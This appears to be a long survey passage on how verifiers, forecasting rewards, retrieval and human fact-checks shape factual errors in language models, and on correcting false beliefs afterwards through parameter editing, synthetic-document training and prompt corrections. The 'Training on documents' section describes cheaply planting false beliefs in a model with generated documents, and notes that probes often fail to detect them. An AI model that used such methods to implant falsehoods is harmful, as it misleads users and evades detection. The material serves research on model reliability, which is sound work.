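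This all-or-nothing result depends on unlimited data and very simple models. The condition also uses averages, which can hide a shared error. A verifier might accept few false statements overall but nearly every copy of a common mistake. If its training text also included the guidebook, it could keep 90% of the answers that give 1931 and only 30% of those that give the correct year, 1932, so selection would make the error more common.

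Feng and colleagues also tested a small model on a task whose answers a computer can calculate, finding the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix. The model's first answer was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. When it wrote 50 candidates, at least one was that close in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close in only 19.2%. The model therefore often produced a correct answer but failed to pick it out.

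A new model trained on 10 million of these predictions, unchecked, did worse than the first model. Training on only the correct predictions nearly doubled the accuracy. With a verifier that let through about half of the wrong predictions, the new model roughly matched the first. The formula is stricter and would allow only a quarter through for a model that is wrong 80% of the time. Perhaps this is because wrong eigenvalues can take many values, while the theory has only one wrong answer per question.

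Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, asked what happens after many rounds of this. In their theory, a program estimates some unknown quantities, generates examples from its estimate, and fits a new estimate to the examples that the verifier accepts. The verifier has its own idea of the right values, $\theta_c$, and rejects examples that are too far from it. Leaving out sampling noise, which disappears if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the estimate $\hat\theta_k$ after $k$ rounds satisfies

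$$\|\hat\theta_k-\theta_c\| \le \rho^k\,\|\hat\theta_0-\theta_c\|$$

where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The lineage therefore ends up at the verifier's belief, whether or not that belief is right.

Suppose a helpline actually receives 10 calls an hour, the verifier's estimate is 10.5, and each round of training moves the model's estimate halfway to the verifier's. A lineage that starts at 7 moves to 8.75, 9.63 and 10.06, which is nearly right, and then drifts on towards 10.5. A developer who stopped after three rounds would have a better estimate than the verifier's, but would need to know the true figure to know when to stop. A stricter verifier with the same estimate would move the lineage towards 10.5 faster, but it would still end there.

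The researchers saw a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on 500 real images, then on its own output for 40 rounds, keeping only the 10% of images that a verifier rated most realistic. The best generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The best verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so the generator indirectly received some of the information in them. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to smaller gains or made the generator worse.

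### Running code and checking proofs

Programs are the fastest verifiers. When a model writes code, software can run it and return the output or an error message, often within seconds. A proof checker tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps. Each check takes little computing power, so a developer can run a very large number of them.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, used outside checking on a large scale. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Nearly all of its training material was therefore machine-made, but this did not fill the corpus with mistakes, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

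These checks cover mathematics and the behaviour of software. They can also correct some stale answers, for example by testing whether the current version of a program still has a certain command. But a proof checker tests only whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so it could not check when the steel for the bridge arrived. A program that passes its tests may also still fail in situations they do not cover.

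### Instruments and experiments

A measurement depends on the world, even if everything written about the subject is wrong. Suppose every handbook gives an alloy's strength as 500 units, but the true figure is 450. If a single test has a standard error of 20, the average of four tests has a standard error of 10, so the handbooks' figure will typically be about five standard errors from the result, however many copies of the handbooks there are.

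Silver and Sutton suggest, but do not test, training AI agents on such signals. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a scientific agent from measured carbon dioxide levels. Their example of an agent that looks for stronger materials by learning from a materials simulator is weaker, because a simulator calculates what existing theory predicts. If the theory is wrong about an alloy, the simulator will probably be wrong too, and an agent trained on it would end up with the same error, much as in Yi and colleagues' result.

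The effort required varies more than for any other kind of check. Reading an internet-connected thermometer takes almost no effort, while finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks can take thousands of patients and several years. Few developers could run such a trial to check a single fact, so most models will have to learn the result from the trial's report.

### Predictions scored by later events

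Some questions answer themselves if a developer waits. A model can state the probability of an event in advance, and the outcome then provides the correct answer. The usual measure is the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

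Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Reporting uncertainty honestly gives a better score on average. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.30.

A forecaster can get a low score without knowing much. As *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out, a constant forecast can do well when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 20% of the events in a test happen, answering 20% every time scores 0.16.

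In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events from mid-2024 onwards. The events took place after the model's pretraining data ended, and for each question it saw only news from before the forecast date. Its Brier score on 293 later questions from the forecasting site Metaculus improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times larger scored 0.211 without this training. The average gap between Qwen3-32B's stated probabilities and how often the events happened also fell, from 22 percentage points to 10.

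Before training, the model was barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. The paper does not compare the trained model with a constant forecast. If about 23% of the Metaculus questions had resolved yes, a constant forecast of 23% would also have scored 0.179. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how often such events happen, which is useful but is not knowledge about any particular event.

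Another drawback of yes-or-no questions is that bad reasoning often leads to the right answer by luck. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used about 248,000 news articles to create 52,183 questions with short answers, such as a name or a place. The model had to give an answer and the probability $q$ that it was right. A correct answer earned $1-(1-q)^2$ points and a wrong one lost $q^2$.

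By itself, this rule gives a model little reward for attempting hard questions. If its best guess has a 5% chance of being right, a model that reports that probability honestly receives an average of only 0.0025 points. Rewarding only correct answers, on the other hand, does not penalize overconfidence. Chandak and colleagues found that the first reward reduced exploration on hard questions and the second harmed calibration, so they combined the two. On events from May to August 2025, their 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger commercial models. However, training made the model a worse forecaster when the researchers left hints in the questions that gave away the answers.

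In both studies, the events were already over when training began. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained three small open models on events that had not yet happened. Each evening, its software gave the models 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range, and the models had to search the web before answering. The following evening, the software looked up the outcomes, scored the answers, and used the scores to train the models.

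After eight days, all three models forecast better on a common set of 500 questions. The experiments needed only modest computing power and ran on two graphics processors. Finding the outcomes was harder, and the researchers discarded an average of 36% of the questions because the software could not retrieve their outcomes on time. The models could find betting odds online, so they may partly have learned to look up what other forecasters thought.

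*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model on a single outcome, even a correct one, can lead it to rationalise what happened. If an event with a 30% chance takes place, a reckless forecast of 90% will score better than a careful one of 30%, so it takes many questions to show which way of reasoning is better. According to Han, Zhang and colleagues, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used more than 110,000 resolved events from the betting site Polymarket.

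Forecasting can correct general beliefs about the world, such as how often governments meet their own deadlines. It can't correct a belief about the year a bridge opened unless a future event reveals the year, such as an archive publishing its records. It may still help indirectly with such facts, because Chandak and colleagues found that the improvement in calibration carried over to other kinds of question. Better calibration makes a model's confidence a better guide to when it should answer "I don't know".

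### Human ratings and fact-checks

People can rate answers on almost any subject, but their ratings add new information only if they find something out first. A rater who remembers the guidebook will approve the answer 1931 unless they check the archive.

Silver and Sutton similarly distinguish prejudgements from grounded feedback. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that it will work gives a prejudgement, while someone who bakes the cake and reports how it tastes gives grounded feedback. They argue that a model trained on prejudgements cannot discover better ideas than its raters recognise. For ordinary facts, the raters' judgement is often good enough, since a good fact-checker knows more about where to look than most writers do.

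Comparing a model's output with work people have already done takes less effort than collecting new human judgements. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarise news articles, then kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with summaries by professional writers. A model trained on this selection scored higher than one trained on all the professionals' summaries. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but when it made the selection instead, the result was about the same as choosing at random, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better verifier.

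The score in that experiment counted matching words, so a summary with the wrong year would lose only one match. Checking the year itself takes a person's time. The fact-checkers in Dolezal and colleagues' study covered at most 250 articles, while AlphaProof generated 100 million checked proofs. Developers therefore have to choose which facts people should check. Popular questions are an obvious choice, but other sources are least likely to correct errors about rarely mentioned subjects.

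### Retrieval brings newer text

Retrieval can provide information on more subjects than any other method and uses few resources per question, but what it returns is still text. A page published this morning may report a new observation, or its writer may have copied an old page or asked a chatbot. Retrieved pages can show which of two accounts of the world is true only if the pages would differ depending on which one is true.

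Chandak and colleagues gave their model extracts from news articles published up to a month before each outcome, which greatly improved its forecasts. They took the articles from fixed monthly archives because search engines are unreliable about dates. Publishers update old pages, and later events can affect which pages rank highest. The archives had gaps because some publishers had blocked Common Crawl from copying their sites, including Reuters and the Associated Press, which do a great deal of original reporting. A system can therefore have access to many pages that repeat a report but not to the report itself.

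Web search does not guarantee a current answer either, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test of voter questions showed.

Model-written pages add a further risk, as when a small website misled ChatGPT about Burke County. Visokay and colleagues found that 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites contained text that a model had generated or edited. At that rate, ten pages fetched at random would have about a 71% chance of including at least one with such text. Search engines don't choose pages at random, so the real figure could be higher or lower, and many pages with model-written text will be accurate.

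The danger is greatest when the page and the chatbot share a source. For example, a language model that learned the date 1931 from the guidebook might write an encyclopedia article. A chatbot that had learned the same date could fetch that article to check its answer, find a match and cite it. The reader would see a link to a reference work, but the only evidence would still be the guidebook. A link to a scan of the council's register would be much better, because the reader could see the original entry.

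### When the judge is a model that reads the web

Developers who want to reward factual accuracy on a large scale often can't pay people to check every answer, so they may use a second model as the judge. Turtel and colleagues point out that if the judge sees only what the first model saw, its rewards can pass on its own biases. In their experiment, the first model forecast events, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each event had happened by reading news published after the forecast date. The judge never saw the forecasts, and the researchers discarded questions it could not settle with high confidence.

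This is better than a second opinion because the judge has information that the forecaster lacked. Turtel and colleagues say that the judge's errors merely add noise, which would be true if the errors were random. If an event is 95% certain and the judge misreports 5% of outcomes at random, the forecast with the best expected score is 90.5%, so training would make the model slightly too cautious. But errors from reading the web may not be random. If most news sites repeat the same false report, the judge will probably accept it, and training will reward the model for predicting what the sites reported.

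The judge in Chandak and colleagues' experiment had an easier task: deciding whether the model's answer meant the same as the one in the source article. Two judge models agreed on about 97% of the grades, and manual checks found that at least 95% of their grades correctly reflected whether the answer matched the article. If the article was wrong, an accurate judge would still reward an answer that repeated its error.

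A developer could use the same approach for older facts by asking a model for the opening dates of thousands of bridges, having a judge search the web for each one, and rewarding the dates that the pages support. The model should then invent fewer dates, because an invented date will rarely match any page. But for the bridge in the guidebook, the judge would find nine pages that give 1931 and reward the mistake. More training would only make the model's answers match the judge's more closely. The judge would do better if it could request archive records, or if it withheld the reward whenever all the pages seemed to derive from one source.

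### Which facts a check can reach

The subject of a claim largely determines how anyone can check it, and at what cost.

| Kind of fact | Examples | What can check it | Delay and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | Whether a program runs; today's temperature; a polling deadline | Software, an instrument or an official register | Seconds to hours, and little money |
| Checkable later | Who will win an election; tomorrow's pork price | The event, and a reliable report of it | Days to years of waiting |
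| Checkable at high cost | Whether a drug works; how an alloy ages | A trial or a long experiment | Often years, and a great deal of money |
| Past and known only from records | When a bridge opened; what a witness said | Archives and physical remains | A search by an expert, if the evidence survives |

Many stale answers concern facts in the first row. An official database could usually correct a chatbot's wrong voting deadline within seconds, provided the database is up to date and the system consults it.

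Facts in the last row can range from easy to impossible to check. If an archive scans its registers and puts them online, everyone, including later models, can easily check thousands of dates. If a fire has destroyed the only register and nothing else recorded the opening, it may be impossible to determine whether the year was 1931 or 1932. The best a model can then do is describe the surviving evidence and how uncertain it is.

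How easily an answer can be checked affects which errors training removes. A developer can reward a model millions of times for correct code and perhaps never for a correct date from an archive. Good results on easily checked questions are therefore weak evidence of a model's accuracy on questions that are harder to check.

### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly. But in their first tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. These results are early, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models. The reviewers also judged the papers in advance, in Silver and Sutton's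 sense, without waiting to see whether the work proved useful.

Silver and Sutton are more optimistic about extending machine learning beyond tasks with neat answers. They argue that an agent should act, observe the consequences and learn from them over months or years. They write that without this contact, an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A model trained on experts' answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits, and people moved past such beliefs partly by running experiments. They think there is plenty of feedback to learn from, including crop yields, exam results, energy use, profits and likes.

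Several of these signals measure success rather than truth. A chatbot that learned from likes could get better at telling people what they already believe. Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from users to adjust which signals count, but users may not notice a false answer that pleases them. Exam results would be a better signal for a language tutor, though a tutor trained on them would also learn any mistakes in the marking scheme.

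The two views are compatible. If learning from consequences works as well as Silver and Sutton believe, we would expect a gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks, because feedback from code and proofs is plentiful. The views differ more on timing: in April 2025 Silver and Sutton called the transition to learning from experience imminent, while in November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still saw the gap widening. Whether the gap closes depends largely on how many open-ended tasks have consequences that someone can measure soon enough to train on.

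Many factual errors have consequences too slight to reveal them. An agent could book journeys across the bridge, check its traffic and monitor its repairs for years without finding any evidence that the 1931 date is wrong. To find the mistake, it would have to ask an archivist for the register, and someone would first have to decide that this date, out of millions, was worth the archivist's time.

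## Correcting a false belief after training

Suppose an archivist finds the council's register showing that the bridge opened in 1932. A model that has already been trained may still answer 1931. Its developer can change the parameters that produce the answer, train the model further on documents that give the right year, or leave the model as it is and put the correction in the prompt.

Researchers usually test these methods by planting false facts, because a model is unlikely to have learned them already. If the model then answers and acts as though a planted fact were true, they say it believes that fact.

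### Editing the parameters

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers that represent a token by large matrices. ROME, a method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats one of these matrices, $W$, as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out the steps. The software records the key $k_*$, which is the set of numbers entering the matrix at the last token of the subject, here the bridge's name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that would make the model output 1932. Finally, it adds a correction $\Delta$ to the matrix so that this key produces that value. The simplest such correction is

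$$\Delta=\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

This also shifts the value for any other key $k$, by

$$\Delta k=\frac{k_*^{\top}k}{k_*^{\top}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

If the fraction is close to zero, the other fact's value hardly changes. If it is 0.5, that value receives half of the correction made to the bridge's value. ROME uses a refined version of the formula that changes the values for other keys less.

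ROME edits one fact at a time, in one direction. Changing the model's answer about Seattle's iconic landmark doesn't change its answer about what the Space Needle is; that takes a second edit. A later method, MEMIT, calculates a single correction for many facts, and its successors, such as AlphaEdit, add further protection for unrelated facts.

### Linked facts and denials

One correction usually requires others. If Lionel Messi changes clubs, his league and country of residence may change too, as *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) points out. Other facts should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a new US president, which normally means a new first lady but not a new capital or currency. Correcting the bridge's opening year should change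 its age and the date of its centenary, but not its length.

Edited models often fail to make these changes. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), which summarises earlier tests, they do worse when more reasoning steps separate the question from the edit. Edits also spread where they shouldn't. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that they tend to affect facts stored in similar parameters, even unrelated or contradictory ones. This can happen because, in the formula above, the spread depends on the overlap between keys, not on whether the facts are logically related. *RippleBench*, by Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, gives an example in which removing a model's knowledge of virology damages its knowledge of allergies.

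Model editing has a more basic weakness, which appears when sentences deny a fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on facts such as the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, which they changed to English. They made some edits with "is" and others with "is not", then asked the model to complete both kinds of sentence. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B answered "English", or the equivalent for other facts, after 2,000 edits with MEMIT.

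| Statement used for the edit | Sentence to complete | First dataset (Multi-Counterfact) | Second dataset (Wiki-Counterfact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her language is English | Her language is … | 98.2% | 77.5% |
| Her language is English | Her language is not … | 69.4% | 6.2% |
| Her language is not English | Her language is not … | 97.8% | 73.7% |
| Her language is not English | Her language is … | 81.5% | 43.6% |

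An edit saying that Darrieux's language was not English often made the model say that it was English. This is partly because these editing methods act at the name "Darrieux", before the model reads the "not". A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the name are the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". Only the rest of the model can take the "not" into account.

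Unedited models also have trouble with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that when a question was negated, recent models repeated the same answer in 37% to 71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. This probably causes some of the failures on negated sentences. But it can't explain the answers to plain sentences after a negated edit, or why Qwen2.5-7B, edited with MEMIT, gave the new answer in 93.4% of tests on the first dataset but correctly answered only 37.3% of true-or-false questions about the same edits.

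### Edits in realistic use

Papers on editing commonly report success rates of about 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 38.5% for six methods used to correct Llama-2-7B's wrong answers, with a separate edit for each question. That average includes two methods that rarely worked. The best method, a form of further training, corrected 61% of the answers, and ROME corrected 59%.

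Much of the difference came from how researchers scored the answers. Many fed the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer as it wrote, and cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. With the output cut off, ROME scored 95.4% on Llama-3-8B in one comparison. When the output ran until the model ended it, the score fell to 47.8%, because the model often went on to repeat or contradict itself. For instance, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

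Corrections also arrive over time, and each edit can damage earlier ones. After 1,000 edits made one by one, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. Models edited with the further-training method answered 40.5% correctly on average, but their answers to unrelated questions stayed the same in at most 20% of cases. MEMIT worked best when it made all the edits in one batch, so a developer could redo the whole batch on the unedited model whenever a new correction arrived. Even then, fewer than 30% of 1,000 edits succeeded.

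Editing a model can also make it worse at using retrieved documents. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, then asked it about facts the edits hadn't touched. For each question, the system fetched a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 45.4% after editing with MEMIT and to 47.1% after a gentle form of further training.

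The gently trained model's perplexity on ordinary text tripled, but its score on the MMLU exam did not change, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage. Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, even though all their edits had succeeded by the usual measure.

### Training on documents that state the correction

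A developer can instead imitate pretraining by having another model write thousands of documents that treat the new fact as true, then training on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false facts. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's decision to turn down a new league in 2022, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. For each fact, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbook passages, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They compared the result with AlphaEdit and with the most convincing of 20 prompts that Claude wrote.

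The researchers did more than ask the model about each false fact. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers had the model write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and had another model argue against the false fact over four turns of conversation.

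AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The prompted model used the false facts in its work but often abandoned them under pressure. The model trained on documents also used them, and usually defended all but the most absurd. Longer reasoning barely helped. In a separate test, a reasoning model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

The method is fairly cheap for a single fact. Training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents was enough to instill a plausible one, and generating 40,000 documents cost about $80 with one small commercial model and $16 with another. A model trained on paraphrases of one text, rather than on varied documents, could reproduce the fact but applied it less well in other contexts. Replacing well-known people and institutions in the documents with invented ones made no difference.

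The bridge's opening year is most like the plausible facts, so a few thousand documents would probably be enough to replace 1931 with 1932. This is an inference, since the experiment planted falsehoods and most of its tests involved one fact at a time. A correction may also introduce new errors. Thousands of invented articles about the opening in 1932 would need made-up details, such as the name of the mayor who cut the ribbon, and the model could learn those too.

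This training has other side effects. Slocum and colleagues' models at first brought up the planted subject where it didn't belong, so the researchers added ordinary web pages and put a special tag before each invented document. Sutradhar and Roger found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) that training on documents about a single false fact also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist.

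The method does not depend on the new fact being true. Anyone who can train an open model can use it to plant a falsehood, and a developer who trusts an inaccurate source can do so by mistake. Finding the falsehood afterwards may be hard. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained probes on its activations to tell the two apart. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

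### Putting the correction in the prompt

A correction in the prompt does not change the model's parameters. The developer can include it in the instructions the model receives before every conversation, or have a retrieval system fetch it when someone asks about the bridge. The correction takes effect at once and is easy to withdraw, but the old answer returns when it is missing from the prompt.

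Correcting a model in the prompt also works least well against popular mistakes. Gottesman and colleagues found that the more often a subject and an answer had appeared together in pretraining, the less often a correction in the prompt changed the model's answer. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that a user who insisted on 1931 might persuade the model to abandon the right year.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to make facts in the prompt work more like learned ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with each document's fact in a marked section of the prompt, then tested the model by putting new facts in that section. On simple questions, the original model answered in line with the new fact, without mentioning the prompt, 9% of the time. After training on 100 facts, this rose to 65%, and after 10,000, to 86%. Under pressure, the trained model still abandoned the new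 fact more readily than models trained on documents about that one fact.

The researchers wanted to build better safety tests, so they counted it as a failure when a model named the prompt as its source. When the goal is to correct a fact, naming the prompt is an advantage, because a reader who learns that the year 1932 comes from a note the developer supplied can ask what the note is based on.

### Why a published correction may not reach a model

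People normally correct public errors by publishing a denial, but the denial has to repeat the error, and a model trained on it learns from the repetition too. An article explaining that "vegetative electron microscopy" is nonsense gives the model more examples of those three words in a row.

Slocum and colleagues tested how well a warning keeps a model from believing false claims in its training documents. They added a note to the top of every invented document saying that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the note also identified the false claims. When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, a model identified them as false. Yet training on them instilled the plausible claims almost as firmly as training without the note, though it instilled the absurd ones less firmly.

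A different instruction did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction listing the false facts and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. Perhaps it had learned to link those answers to the instruction, which it had not done with the warnings.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Process Negation* that models have internal parts that handle "not" correctly, but that later layers override them with simple shortcuts. Disabling the parts responsible for the shortcuts greatly improved the answers.

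None of these experiments reproduces pretraining, where a denial appears among many other pages. In Slocum and colleagues' test, apart from the warning, every document about the subject supported the falsehood. A good debunking article also explains what really happened. Still, the results suggest that "the bridge opened in 1932" is a safer correction than "the bridge did not open in 1931", which includes only the wrong year.

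### Retracted papers

Journals formally correct the scientific record by retracting papers and publishing retraction notices. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether language models can identify retracted papers. Thelwall chose 161 papers that had received a lot of public attention and that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave three open models from 2025, which had no web access, each paper's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it.

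OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 recognised 16% and DeepSeek R1 recognised 12%. All three missed the same 125 papers. Even when a model was right, its explanation was usually wrong. Gemma listed fabricated data as one reason a paper on superconductivity had been withdrawn, but that reason was not in the journal's notice.

The models had learned something about retractions, since they wrongly reported one in only about 0.1% of their answers about other papers. They may also have learned more than the test showed, because Thelwall's prompt told them to answer from the title and abstract, and they often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction. A chatbot that searches the web could do much better.

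More encouragingly, the models recognised retractions in eight of nine attempts when given the full text of three papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED". These papers had been included in the comparison group by accident. A correction attached to a paper is easier to use than one in a separate notice, at least when the model is given the paper. But many copies of a retracted paper predate the retraction and lack the label.

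### The next model starts from the old pages

Correcting a finished model leaves its training corpus unchanged. The same pages will still give 1931 nine times and 1932 once, so a developer who pretrains the next model on them from scratch will have to repeat the correction. A successor that starts from the corrected parameters may give the right year for a while, but further training on the old pages will push it back towards 1931.

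Publishing the corrected model's output could help, since it would contain the right year. In this small example, nine new pages with 1932 would outnumber the pages with the old mistake. But other companies' models may continue to generate pages with 1931.

Correcting the corpus starts with finding the pages that mention the subject, and searching for its name is not enough. An article may call the Buffalo Bills football team "Buffalo" or just "the team". Gottesman and colleagues built an index of Wikipedia that links such mentions to the right subject. More than 97% of the passages it retrieved were relevant, compared with as few as 27% for searches by name.

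Labelling the 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight processors. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take 1,000 processors about 11 days. A large developer could afford that, but most outside researchers could not. Common Crawl alone contains millions of gigabytes of data, as Snoswell and colleagues note.

Once developers have found the pages, they can delete them, change the year or add a note. Deleting a page loses everything else on it, and the experiments with warnings suggest that a note may not be enough. Changing the year is probably more effective, though it makes the training text misreport what the guidebook said. A sentence such as "the bridge opened in 1932, although an early guidebook gives 1931" would preserve both facts.

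Correcting the live web page isn't enough either, because any archived snapshot of the Burke County website from before its owner fixed the mistake would still contain it. Developers who train on old snapshots would need a lasting list of corrections, with the evidence for each, to apply to every new corpus. Much of this work has already been done for scientific papers, because Retraction Watch keeps a list of retractions that developers could match against their training text.

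Outsiders can't tell whether secretive developers keep such lists, and copyright takedowns have hindered attempts to reconstruct their training data, according to Snoswell and colleagues. The partnerships that supply chatbots with official voting information mostly take effect when a user asks a question. Researchers could learn more by testing each new model on the same corrected facts with web search switched off. If an old mistake came back, the correction had probably not reached the training data.
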